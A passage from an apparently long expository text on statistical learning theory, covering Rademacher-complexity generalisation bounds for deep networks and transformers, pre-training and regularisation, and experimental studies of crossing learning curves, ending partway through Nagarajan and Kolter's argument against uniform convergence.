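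Depth is the other difficulty. An earlier bound by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues contained the factor 2ᴸ, along with the product of the layers' *Frobenius norms* (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The proof strips off one layer at a time and pays a factor of 2 for removing each ReLU. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, strip the layers inside an exponential, as in the proof of Massart's lemma. The factors still multiply to 2ᴸ, but the logarithm taken at the end turns this into L ln 2, and a good choice of the free parameter t leaves only a square root. For Frobenius norms of at most M₁, …, M_L, they prove

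Radₛ(F) ≤ X(√(2L ln 2) + 1) × M₁M₂…M_L / √n.

The table gives the number above √n for inputs of length 1, with constants ignored in the earlier bound.

| Layers | Earlier bound, norms of 1 | New bound, norms of 1 | New bound, norms of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.6 | 116 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.7 | 4,837 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 6.3 | 6.6 million |

With Δ = 0.05 and a loss whose slope is at most 1, the bounds for five-layer and ten-layer networks cross at about 1,900 examples if every weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of 1, and at about 36 billion if every norm is 2. A norm of 2 is small, since the 100 × 100 identity matrix has a norm of 10.

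Better proofs can remove the remaining √L but not the product of norms. A ReLU network with one unit per layer computes a linear function followed by a single ReLU, however many layers it has, so depth alone need not add capacity. Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't depend on depth or width when the product of norms is bounded, but it shrinks only like n^(−1/4), up to logarithms. If both models had such bounds, halving Δ would multiply the crossing sample size by 16. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) refines the √L bound so that it often has no explicit depth factor. However, Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to the product of norms for the class of all networks within those norm limits. They also prove that limiting the spectral norms alone cannot give a bound independent of width.

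### Bounds for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, a step called attention computes a weighted average for each position over the others. Bounds for transformers raise the further question of whether capacity grows with sequence length.

Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, describe each weight matrix by its singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. An index p between 0 and 2 sets how these are summed. Setting p = 0 gives the rank of the matrix, and p = 2 gives its squared Frobenius norm. The bound holds for all values of p at once, so the analyst can choose the best p for each matrix after training. This flexibility adds a small term to the bound, which grows only logarithmically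 with sequence length.

The newer bound improves on earlier work mainly in how it depends on depth. For L layers of width N and rank at most r, its capacity factor is √(rLN), ignoring constants and logarithms. Under the same limits, a 2022 bound by Benjamin Edelman and colleagues gives Cᴸ × L^(3/2) × √(rN), where C is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a change in its input. With 12 layers and C = 2, the older factor is about 49,000 times as large. This comparison uses worst-case conversions between norms, so it need not hold for a particular trained network.

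Sakai and Imaizumi computed the leading factors of the bounds for a family of small published BERT language models, scaled each curve to start at 1, and found that theirs grew more slowly with depth and width than the others. They report no absolute values and say the absolute bounds are probably vacuous at this scale. The best choice was p = 0 for every matrix, so the experiment supports the rank-based version and shows no benefit from intermediate values of p. Their theorem covers a simplified model with a single attention unit per layer and no residual connections.

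In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use offset Rademacher complexity and state a rate of 1/n, with no dependence on sequence length in the norm-based version. They give no numerical values. The stated rate needs caution because the norm-based theorem takes the logarithm of a quantity that is already a logarithm in the lemma it rests on. If the lemma's estimate is used directly, their general inequality gives only n^(−1/3), which is worse than the slow rate of 1/√n. The rank-based version does not have this error, but it states the 1/n rate for losses such as the absolute error without any variance condition. That rate cannot hold for every source, because under absolute error even a model that predicts one constant can have an estimation error of order 1/√n when the labels are close to fair coin flips.

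In other settings, a longer sequence lowers the bound. He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, study a one-layer transformer trained on m prompts, each containing t solved examples of a linear regression and a new case to answer. Under several smoothness assumptions, the complexity is at most of order √(D ln t/(mt)), where D is the number of weights. Trainable position markers, which encode each example's position in the prompt, add a term of order √(d/m) for d input features, and this term does not shrink as the prompt gets longer. The order of the examples is irrelevant in linear regression, so the markers bring no approximation gain (Δ = 0), and the model without them has the lower bound at every sample size. He and Xing's simulations agree with the bounds in direction, as the generalisation gap is consistently larger for the model with markers.

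### A smaller norm budget raises the approximation error

These bounds seem to recommend small norms, but a limit on the norms also restricts which functions the network can compute. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, quantify the cost. Let K limit the product of the layers' norms, here the largest sum of absolute entries in any row, and let L be the depth. The targets are functions of d inputs on the unit cube with smoothness r, where r = 1 means that the output never changes faster than the input. If d > 2r, then for some target every network within the budget has a maximum error of at least order

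(K²L)^(−r/(d−2r)).

The proof uses an upper bound on Rademacher complexity to derive a lower bound on approximation error. It divides the cube into Nᵈ cells and puts a small bump in each, pointing up or down, with a height of order N^(−r) so that the function stays smooth enough. There are at least 2^(Nᵈ/4) such patterns that differ from each other in at least an eighth of the cells. If networks within the budget could approximate all of them to within a fraction of the bump height, their outputs on the grid would have to be equally varied. But their Rademacher complexity on the grid is at most of order K√L/√(Nᵈ), which limits how many clearly different outputs they can produce. Both conditions can hold only if N^(d−2r) is at most of order K²L. A finer grid therefore has at least one pattern that no network in the class can approximate this closely. The proof treats a slowly growing logarithm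 as a constant, so the lower bound is best read as correct up to logarithms.

With ten inputs and r = 1, the floor falls like K^(−1/4) at fixed depth. Halving the floor requires a budget 16 times as large, which multiplies the capacity estimate by 16 and the sample size needed for a given estimation error by 256. If networks could attain the floor, the best budget would balance K^(−1/4) against K/√n, so it would grow like n^(2/5) and the total error would fall like n^(−1/10). Each increase in the budget would then be a small crossover, where a looser limit starts to give a lower total error.

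The theorem concerns the hardest target in the class. A network with small weights may represent a particular target exactly, and then a tight weight budget lowers the capacity without adding approximation error. Maiale and colleagues prove an upper bound with a different exponent, so how much approximation error a budget adds remains open even in the worst case.

### Pre-training and regularisation

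Pre-training sets a model's weights on a large general dataset, and the analyst then adjusts, or *fine-tunes*, them on n examples of the actual task. The relevant capacity is that of the region of weights that fine-tuning searches.

For linear functions with one output, the Rademacher complexity provably depends on the radius of the region of allowed weights and not on its centre. Let the weights be w₀ + u, where w₀ is the pre-trained vector and u has length at most B. The prediction is w₀·x + u·x. The first term is the same for every function in the class, so it adds nothing to the complexity, which is proportional to B.

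Suppose a small model has C1 = 5, and a linear model on a billion features needs weights of length 100 if the search starts from zero, so C2 = 100. With inputs of length 1, Δ = 0.05 and a loss with slope at most 1, the bounds cross at about 14.4 million examples. If good weights lie within distance 6 of a pre-trained vector w₀, C2 falls to 6 and the bounds cross at 1,600 examples. These sample sizes follow from the theorem, but only experiments can show that pre-training puts w₀ that close to good weights.

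Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, prove a version for deep networks. If each layer has norm at most Bⱼ and moves at most Dⱼ from its pre-trained value, the complexity term is proportional to

(D₁/B₁ + … + D_L/B_L) × (2B₁)(2B₂)…(2B_L) / √n,

with no direct dependence on the number of weights. For ten layers with norms of 1, cutting the allowed movement from 1 to 0.01 per layer makes the bound 100 times smaller, but the factor 2¹⁰ remains. The theorem also requires pre-trained weights that are independent of the fine-tuning data. Gouk and colleagues expect better pre-training to need less movement, which is an interpretation and not part of the proof.

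A similar argument applies to networks trained from random starting weights. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) bound the complexity of networks with one hidden layer. One term of their bound uses the distance each hidden unit's incoming weights have moved, multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights and summed over all hidden units. Width enters this term only logarithmically, and a lower bound matches the result up to a constant. The starting weights still contribute a separate term, because training also changes the output layer. For deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) avoids the exponential depth factor of earlier analyses by studying only networks near the starting point. Lei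 and Xie cite experimental observations that training tends to stay near its start.

Centring the search region on a non-zero matrix instead of zero can make a size-independent guarantee impossible. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, consider a weight matrix followed by a fixed function that combines all the outputs and never changes faster than they do. If the region is centred on zero, a guarantee independent of the matrix's size exists, but the sample size it needs grows exponentially with B²/ε², where ε is the target accuracy. For a single output, it grows only like B²/ε². If the centre is a non-zero matrix, no size-independent guarantee is possible, even when that matrix has a very small spectral norm. They do prove one for networks with a single hidden layer and smooth activation functions. So weights that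 stay close to their starting values imply low capacity for some architectures, but not in general.

Regularisation shrinks the region around its centre. For linear models, adding a penalty on squared weight length is equivalent to suitably limiting the length. Gouk and colleagues show that this equivalence fails for deep networks, where a penalty may leave the distance from the centre unlimited. They instead pull the weights back inside the allowed region after each training step, which gave better predictions than the penalties in their experiments. A smaller region does not fully explain why networks predict well, since weight decay barely changed the normalised margins or the test error in the AlexNet experiments.

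The clearest example of a huge model with a small capacity is one whose weights stay fixed. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) analyses a fixed transformer for which the learner chooses only a text prompt of at most ℓ tokens from a vocabulary of T. There are at most (T + 1)^ℓ such prompts, so the complexity is at most √(2ℓ ln(T + 1)/n), however many weights the transformer has. For the error rate, Massart's lemma gives half of this. With T = 50,000, the capacity constants are 7.4 for prompts of up to 10 tokens and 10.4 for up to 20. If the longer prompts reduce the approximation error by 0.05, the bounds cross at about 14,900 examples. The bound assumes that the transformer's weights do not depend on the n examples. If those examples were also in its pre-training data, a prompt's low training error could reflect memorisation, and the bound would no longer apply.

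## Crossings measured in experiments

The capacity constants in the formulas for n* come from proofs, but experimenters can do without them by measuring the two learning curves directly. They set some examples aside for testing, train both models on random subsets of the rest at increasing sizes, and average the test errors over many repetitions. This shows where the measured errors cross, rather than the bounds, but only if the crossing falls within the range of sizes tested.

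In 1997, Niels Mørch and colleagues reported that linear models generalised better than neural networks when trained on a few brain scans, but worse when trained on many. Later studies covered dozens or hundreds of datasets, enough to examine how often learning curves cross and whether differences in capacity explain the crossings.

### Logistic regression against decision trees

Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, compared logistic regression with decision trees on 36 real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. A decision tree splits the examples by one feature at a time, and it can keep adding splits as examples accumulate. They averaged each learning curve over ten random divisions of the data, and the largest training sets ranged from 320 examples to 1.2 million.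 They counted a difference only if neither method's average lay within one standard deviation of the other's.

| Outcome | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Trees overtook logistic regression | 11 |
| Logistic regression overtook trees | 4 |
| Trees ahead at every size | 9 |
| Logistic regression ahead at every size | 5 |
| No clear winner at the largest size | 6 |
| Answer depended on the performance measure | 1 |

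The capacity explanation fits the eleven datasets where trees overtook logistic regression, which can only draw a flat boundary between the two outcomes, so its error soon stops falling. In nearly every dataset its error had levelled off or was about to, while the trees' error was almost always still falling at the largest sample size.

The four reversed crossings are harder to explain. If logistic regression had both the smaller capacity and the smaller approximation error on these datasets, one would expect it to lead at every sample size. But it may not be simple relative to a small sample, because it fits a weight for every feature and for every extra category of a feature. On one of the four datasets, which concerns company reputations, a version that drops uninformative features was clearly more accurate up to at least 1,000 examples than the full version, which was probably overfitting.

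Noise also affects which method is more accurate. Perlich and colleagues measured how separable the two outcomes were in each dataset by the highest *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) that any method reached. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On three datasets, every method was nearly perfect. Among the others with a best AUC of at least 0.85, trees were more accurate at the largest sample size on all but two. Where the best AUC was 0.8 or less, logistic regression was more accurate on six datasets and trees on two, with no clear difference on five.

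The exact regression formula is consistent with this. Its crossover sample size grows with the ratio of noise variance to omitted signal, so the crossing comes later on noisier data and sometimes requires more samples than the dataset contains. The separability measure is partly circular, though, because a dataset on which only trees do well counts as separable because trees do well on it.

On the largest dataset, about patents, logistic regression led until the training sets held more than 100,000 examples, and trees were ahead at 1.2 million. Someone comparing the methods on 50,000 patents would have picked the wrong one for the full data. To show how much training size affects the comparison, Perlich and colleagues chose the size on each dataset that most favoured trees, which gave trees 22 wins, 13 ties and one loss on accuracy. With the sizes that most favoured logistic regression, trees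 had eight wins, 14 ties and 14 losses.

This helps to explain some older results. A benchmark by Lim, Loh and Shih ranked logistic regression above the tree program C4.5 on average over 32 datasets, but its training sets averaged only 900 examples. In 1996, Ron Kohavi compared naive Bayes, another simple method, with trees on nine datasets. On eight of them, one method led at every size, and Kohavi concluded that in most cases the curves would not cross even with much more data. Viering and Loog note that Perlich and colleagues question this conclusion because the datasets may have been too small to reach the crossing.

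The crossing also depends on the performance measure. On census income data, trees became more accurate than logistic regression at around 10,000 examples but still had a lower AUC at 40,000. Whenever trees overtook logistic regression, they did so on accuracy at the same sample size as on AUC or a smaller one. A different loss changes both the approximation gap and the capacity constants, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a single crossing size for a pair of models.

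The formula for n* gives no number for these trees. If nothing limits its splits, a tree can reproduce any labels on distinct inputs, so the class of all trees has a Rademacher complexity of 1 at every sample size. C4.5, however, grows small trees on small samples and larger ones as n increases. The experiment therefore compares a fixed class with one that expands with n, whereas the formula assumes both are fixed.

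Perlich and colleagues also tried a hybrid on California housing data, giving the tree the logistic regression's predicted probability as an extra input. The hybrid performed about as well as the better method at each sample size, and near the crossing it was clearly better than both.

According to Viering and Loog, Strang and colleagues (2018) compared linear and non-linear models on 294 datasets and found evidence that non-linear models are better when datasets are large. The number of features also mattered. This comparison is weaker evidence of a crossing than two learning curves from one source, because large datasets may also differ from small ones in noise or subject matter.

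### Two linear classifiers whose curves cross

A difference in capacity cannot explain every crossing. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared naive Bayes with logistic regression. Naive Bayes estimates how common each feature value is within each class, then adds up the evidence as if the features were independent. Logistic regression fits all the weights together to predict the labels. The learning curves crossed on seven of 15 datasets, by Viering and Loog's count. Naive Bayes typically does better on small samples and logistic regression on large ones.

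With yes-or-no features, both methods choose from the same class of linear classifiers, so they have the same approximation error and Rademacher complexity. Δ and the capacity gap are therefore zero, and the formula for n* gives zero divided by zero.

Naive Bayes and logistic regression can end up with different error rates when a record contains duplicated evidence. Suppose a medical record contains two test results. Test A is right in 70% of cases and test B in 80%, the two tests err independently, and both diagnoses are equally common. By mistake, the record lists A three times. Naive Bayes treats the copies as separate evidence, so each adds ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 to the score, 2.5 in all, while B adds ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4. When the tests disagree, naive Bayes therefore follows A, and its error rate approaches 30% as the number of training records grows. Logistic regression learns to follow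 B, and its error rate approaches 20%, the best possible rate.

In this example, the estimation error of naive Bayes tends to 0.10 instead of zero. The bound 2C/√n on estimation error does not apply to naive Bayes, because its proof relies on ERM returning a function with the lowest training error in the class. Only the bound on the gap between risk and training error still applies, and it is the same for both methods.

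The second half of the explanation is speed. Naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately, so an extra feature adds only one more quantity per class that could go wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the counterpart of McDiarmid's for plain averages, m examples per class put all 2d frequencies within 0.1 of their true values with probability at least 95% if

m ≥ ln(4d/0.05)/0.02.

The figure for naive Bayes is about 335 examples per class with ten features and about 565 with 1,000. The number that uniform convergence requires for a linear classifier grows in proportion to the number of features, d, so it increases about a hundredfold over the same range. The comparison slightly favors naive Bayes. Its score adds up d small errors, so its error rate settles this quickly only if the evidence from the features also adds up.

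Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, doubted that the two regimes are reliable. They repeated the experiments on the same 15 datasets, with 1,000 random splits for each training size. For the eight datasets with continuous features, they replaced naive Bayes with linear discriminant analysis with uncorrelated features, its counterpart for normally distributed data. The two regimes appeared on all eight datasets, but on only six when the discriminant analysis also estimated the correlations between features.

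Xue and Titterington mainly question how far the result generalises. If the normal model is correct, discriminant analysis uses large samples more efficiently than logistic regression, so there is no reason to expect logistic regression to overtake it. On these eight datasets, statistical tests mostly rejected the normal model, which may be why logistic regression did well on large samples. Xue and Titterington also point out that naive Bayes does not always give a linear classifier. If a feature's variance differs between the classes, the boundary is curved, and the two methods no longer choose from the same set of classifiers.

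Some of the evidence in the repeated experiments is weaker than it appears from the counts. On four of the eight datasets, the published curves use only a subset of the features. Xue and Titterington selected these features using each whole dataset, including examples that later served as test data, and they note that the results with selection agreed more with the two-regime claim.

Counting parameters also does not explain the results for the discriminant analysis that estimates correlations. On a sonar dataset with 37 selected features, it estimates 74 means and 703 variances and covariances, while logistic regression estimates 38 numbers. Yet across the eight datasets the discriminant analysis generally did better on small samples and about equally well on large ones. Assuming that the data are normal makes each example more informative, even when the assumption is only roughly true.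 Both methods can return the same set of classifiers, so explaining this result by capacity would require measuring the set that each is likely to return.

### The shape of measured learning curves

Many measured learning curves fit the general form of the bounds, a + c·n^(−α), but with exponents other than 1/2 (the slow rate) or 1 (the fast rate). Viering and Loog reviewed studies that fitted formulas to learning curves, and most of those studies favoured a power law plus a constant for the remaining error. But in a study of C4.5 trees on 121 datasets, at least one of the tested formulas fitted well on 86, and an exponential curve was best on 64 of those.

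Joel Hestness and colleagues found that the error of deep networks in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell as a power of the sample size, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, more slowly than the n^(-1/2) slow rate. They enlarged the network as the data grew, so these curves mix estimation error with a shrinking approximation error and do not describe a fixed model class.

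The crossing size depends strongly on the exponent. Two curves that share the exponent α cross at ((c2 − c1)/Δ)^(1/α), so halving Δ multiplies the crossing size by 2^(1/α). That factor is about 7 for α = 0.35, compared with 4 at the slow rate, α = 1/2.

Exact learning curves can also fall much faster than the general bounds. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the label is positive with probability x. Viering and Loog give the expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule with n examples as 1/3 + (3n + 5)/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)). With ten examples the error is within about 0.01 of its limit of 1/3, and the gap shrinks like 1/n².

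A formula of this kind assumes that error never rises with more data. The largest test of that assumption is the database of Yan and colleagues, in which about one in seven learning curves was ill-behaved. On a curated subset of 72 datasets, 11.1% of the curves rose significantly somewhere, and 10.3% were significantly non-convex. The tests were deliberately cautious and treated a curve as well-behaved unless the evidence against it was strong, but up to 5% of curves could still fail by chance.

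Whether two learning curves cross only once depends on the pair of models. Linear discriminant analysis had a rising stretch on 43% of the 72 datasets, usually a peak where the number of examples was close to the number of features. Its rank against another model can change twice around such a peak. On 57% of the datasets, a support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel got worse towards the end of the curve and did not recover. By contrast, none of the gradient boosting curves and only 1.4% of the random forest curves were ill-behaved. Logistic regression and single decision trees were also close to well-behaved, so the crossings that Perlich and colleagues measured are less likely to be caused by bumps in the curves.

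Yan and colleagues found that neural networks had error peaks at particular training sizes and traced them to the way the software divides the data into small batches. At those sizes, the last batch held only one or a few examples, which disturbed the training. The peaks disappeared when the researchers rescaled every feature to the same mean and variance. A crossing caused by such a peak would not be evidence about the models' capacity.

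Two smooth, falling curves can cross twice, as a bound with a 1/n term and one with a 1/√n term did earlier. Yan and colleagues counted a reversal when one method performed better at the smallest sample size and the other at the largest. This count misses curves that cross twice and end in their original order, so it cannot show how often curves cross only once.

They also tested how crossings affect *successive halving*, a procedure that trains many methods on a small sample, drops the worst, and gives the others more data. With five methods whose curves often cross and a first round of 16 examples, the procedure missed both of the best methods about 80% of the time. Results improved when the first round had 59 examples, so many of the damaging crossings probably happen below about 60 examples, far fewer than the 100,000 in the patent data. All these figures are for methods at their default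 settings and could change with tuning.

### A pre-trained network against ridge regression

In *BrainPFN* (Barbano and Wassermann, 2026), the simpler model overtakes the larger one as data accumulate, the reverse of the standard account. Both models predict a person's score on a behavioural test from *functional connectivity*, a table of how strongly the activity of each pair of brain regions varies together. BrainPFN is a network with 4.7 million weights, trained in advance on about a billion synthetic examples built from the real connectivity data of about 4,900 people. For a new prediction task, the network receives data from n people with known scores and predicts the scores of others without any change to its weights. Ridge regression, the simpler model, is a linear model with a penalty on large weights, fitted afresh each time.

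The comparison covered 85 targets in four groups of people. With data from up to 100 people, BrainPFN predicted nearly every target better than ridge regression did. In two of the groups, the share of targets it predicted better fell as the sample grew from 100 to 200 people. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on a working-memory test, with connectivity measured either at rest or during the test.

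| People | At rest: BrainPFN | At rest: ridge | During test: BrainPFN | During test: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.230 | 0.162 |
| 100 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.347 | 0.298 |
| 200 | 0.265 | 0.269 | 0.357 | 0.352 |
| 400 | 0.314 | 0.331 | 0.389 | 0.409 |
| 800 | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.429 | 0.461 |

Ridge regression overtakes between 100 and 200 people for the resting data and between 200 and 400 for the data from the test. The differences near the crossing are less than a tenth of the standard deviation between test groups, so the exact crossing point is uncertain. In the other two groups, which had 597 and 881 people, ridge regression did not overtake on any target.

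Counting weights predicts the wrong order here, but the frozen weights of a pre-trained network add no capacity if they do not depend on the n people. BrainPFN is also more restricted in its inputs. It summarises each person's connectivity by 100 principal components, the combinations of features that vary most, while ridge regression could use up to 800. If the other components carry some signal, BrainPFN has an approximation error that more data cannot remove. Barbano and Wassermann did not test this explanation. Alternatively, their synthetic examples may differ from real scores in ways that matter only when n is large enough.

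The crossing could also be due partly to the set-up, because ridge regression used the same penalty at every sample size. Viering and Loog warn that the best setting can depend strongly on n and recommend choosing it again for each training set. With a better penalty for small samples, ridge regression might have overtaken earlier.

The number of components is central to the theory in *How Much Data is Enough?* (Thompson, 2026), which predicts when complex models overtake simple ones in biomedical data. Thompson describes the data by *modes*, patterns of features that vary together, such as a group of brain regions. In a diagnosis problem, each mode adds some separation between patients and healthy people, but n people are only enough to estimate the strongest K modes reliably. If the data are roughly normal, the AUC of the best linear classifier is Φ(M/√2), where M² is the sum of the K modes'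 contributions and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The modes' contributions to M² often fall as a power of the mode's rank k. Suppose mode k contributes 1/k^β. One mode alone gives an AUC of 0.76. If β = 2, ten modes give 0.81 and a hundred give 0.82, so a model that can use a hundred modes gains almost nothing over one that uses ten. If β = 1, ten modes give 0.89 and a hundred give 0.95, and the richer model should overtake the simpler one once the sample is large enough to estimate the extra modes. The signal in the modes that the simple model leaves out corresponds to Δ, and the noise in poorly estimated modes to estimation error.

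On this account, ridge regression should overtake BrainPFN because it uses more modes, and should do so later, or never, where the extra modes contain little signal. The results for the four groups are consistent with this, but nobody has measured the signal in each mode. Thompson's theory also allows a model with many parameters to need fewer examples than a simple one if it represents the relevant signal in a few modes. Predicting the sample size at which two curves cross would still require knowing how K grows with n.

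### Missing crossings between symmetric and unconstrained networks

Many problems in physics have symmetries. For example, rotating a scene of colliding objects rotates the outcome in the same way. An *equivariant* network has such a symmetry built in, so it can represent only functions that respect it. Researchers often expect this restriction to help on small datasets and an unrestricted network to overtake on large ones.

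Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting the movements of simulated rigid objects. They varied the training computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data. The equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary one's at every budget. With a budget of c operations, the fitted loss curves are 1.03/c^0.268 for the ordinary network and 0.14/c^0.236 for the equivariant one. Extrapolated, they cross at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested. The confidence intervals of the exponents overlap almost completely, so the experiment doesn't establish that the curves cross.

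The capacity account predicts this result. The simulated physics obeys the symmetry, so the restriction excludes no function needed for the task. Δ is therefore zero, and the smaller class has the lower bound at every sample size. The experiment does not match the theory exactly, because the two networks differ in design as well as symmetry and neither is trained to the lowest possible training error.

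Brehmer and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training tokens, here pieces of the objects' surfaces, from 2 million to 200 billion while keeping the computation fixed. The equivariant network's advantage grew as the number of distinct tokens fell. The gap nearly vanished when the ordinary network was trained for thousands of passes on randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the scenes. The network can learn the symmetry from these copies, which restricts the functions that training is likely to return without changing the function class.

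Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building symmetry into a network can grow with data. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and the forces on atoms. When data were the limiting factor, the error fell as n^(−0.31) for the unconstrained network and as n^(−0.39), n^(−0.50) and n^(−0.75) for three networks with increasingly detailed treatments of symmetry. Ten times as much data therefore halves the error of the unconstrained network and cuts the error of the network with the most detailed treatment by a factor of 5.6.

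Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained an unconstrained network on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Adding randomly rotated copies stopped it from overfitting but did not close the gap with the symmetric network, whose error fell faster with extra computation. This differs from the result on rigid objects, but the two studies use different tasks and architectures, so neither settles whether augmentation can generally replace built-in symmetry.

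A smaller class can have a faster rate, so the ranking of the exponents is compatible with the capacity account. The size of the exponents is harder to explain. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that a molecule of N atoms has about 3N coordinates, only three of which are due to rotations, so removing those three should barely change the difficulty of the problem. The networks also differ in ways other than symmetry, such as how many atoms they process together.

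The fits do imply one crossing, between two networks that both respect the symmetry. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, while eSEN, the fastest-improving network, uses richer geometric features. Their fitted curves of error against computation meet at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Beyond that point eSEN has the lower error, because its richer features add something the task needs.

### Direction, size and number of crossings

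The direction of a crossing is easier to predict than its size, but only if capacity means what the learner can do with n examples. Counting weights predicts the wrong direction for BrainPFN and for discriminant analysis with correlations, and comparing the classes of possible classifiers predicts no direction for naive Bayes and logistic regression. When one model has a fixed form and the other can keep adding detail, as with logistic regression and trees, the more flexible model usually overtakes the fixed one, although four of fifteen crossings went in the opposite direction.

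The sample sizes at which the richer model overtakes the simpler one don't follow any simple rule. On the census data, trees became more accurate than logistic regression at about 95 examples per logistic regression weight. On the patent data, this took more than 220 examples per weight, even though the models and software were the same. These ratios depend on the approximation gap and the noise, which vary by dataset and which an analyst doesn't know in advance.

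Few of the experiments could show whether a crossing was the only one. Perlich and colleagues classified each pair by its behaviour at small and large training sizes, and their smallest training sets held about five examples per weight. On some of the nine datasets where trees led at every size tested, they might therefore have been behind at smaller sizes.

None of these learning-curve studies reports a Rademacher bound for its models, so the measured crossings cannot confirm or refute the predicted n*. An analyst could compute a bound for logistic regression from the lengths of the inputs and weights, but the complexity of unrestricted trees is always 1, so this large set of crossings has no n* to compare with. The examples with exact curves gave the ratio of predicted to true crossover size, but these experiments give none for real data.

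## Where the bounds say nothing

An error rate never exceeds 100%, so a bound of 100% or more is *vacuous*, meaning it holds for every classifier. Decision trees without a size limit already gave such a bound, because they can reproduce any labels. Large neural networks can also reproduce any labels, yet they often predict new cases well.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which fall into ten classes, with random ones and trained standard image classifiers on them. An Inception network with 1.65 million weights still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network without any regularisation reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy.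 A larger network fitted 95.2% of 1.28 million random ImageNet labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor.

Rademacher complexity measures this ability to match random signs, so Zhang and colleagues expect the empirical complexity of such networks to be about 1, its maximum. They inferred this from their experiments and did not compute it. They also prove that, for any n distinct inputs with d coordinates, a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels, so a class containing all these networks has complexity 1. When the complexity is 1, the loss class has complexity 1/2, and the theorem adds 2 × 1/2 = 1 to the training error. The bound for the Inception network is therefore at least 100%, while its true error is about 14%.

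Suppose an analyst chooses between this network and a small class with a capacity constant of 2 and a training error of 60%. The small model's bound is 0.6 + 4/√n, which falls below 1 once n exceeds 100 and reaches 0.62 at n = 50,000. The network's bound stays at 1 throughout, because a network that can fit random labels on all 50,000 images can also fit them on any subset. Choosing the model with the lower bound would therefore mean using the small one at every sample size above 100, up to 50,000, although its final error is about four times the network's.

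The formula for n* does not help either, because the network has no fixed capacity constant. If it can memorise n₀ examples, C2 must be at least √n₀/2, which is 112 for CIFAR-10. With Δ = 0.46, the bounds then cross at 228,000 examples or more. If the network could also memorise 228,000 images, the crossing would move beyond a million. The predicted crossing is always larger than the largest dataset the network can memorise, by a factor of roughly 1/Δ² when the small class has little capacity.

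Even with weight decay, the Inception and fully connected networks fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, though AlexNet no longer did. A more promising defence of the bounds is to restrict them to functions that training on real labels would return. The class of all networks contains many others, so the restricted bound could be much smaller.

### Restricting the class to what training returns

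In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured how two bounds that restrict the class using norms and margins change with the number of training examples, n. They trained networks of depth five and width 1,024 on handwritten digits until they classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds scaled better with n when the training batches were larger.

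Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear classification problem in which no measure improves on these norms if the argument relies on two-sided uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training error and risk in both directions. A better measure might still exist for other problems or other kinds of argument.

There are n = 1,000 training examples, and each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a signal part, equal to 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and a noise part with D = 1,024,000 independent normal coordinates of variance 32/D. The noise part has a squared length of about 32 and is independent of the label. The learner starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds y times the input for every training example. The weights on the signal part become 2nu, and the weights on the noise part become the sum of the training examples'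 noise parts, each multiplied by its label.

1. On a new example, the signal part moves the output by 4 in the correct direction. The noise part adds a normal variable with variance 1. The classifier errs only if that variable pushes the output 4 units the wrong way, which happens in about 3 cases in 100,000.
2. On a training example, the weights already contain that example's own noise part, which adds about 32. The output is about 36 in the correct direction, so the training error is zero.
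3. Now reverse the sign of the noise part in every training example and keep the labels. The output becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong.
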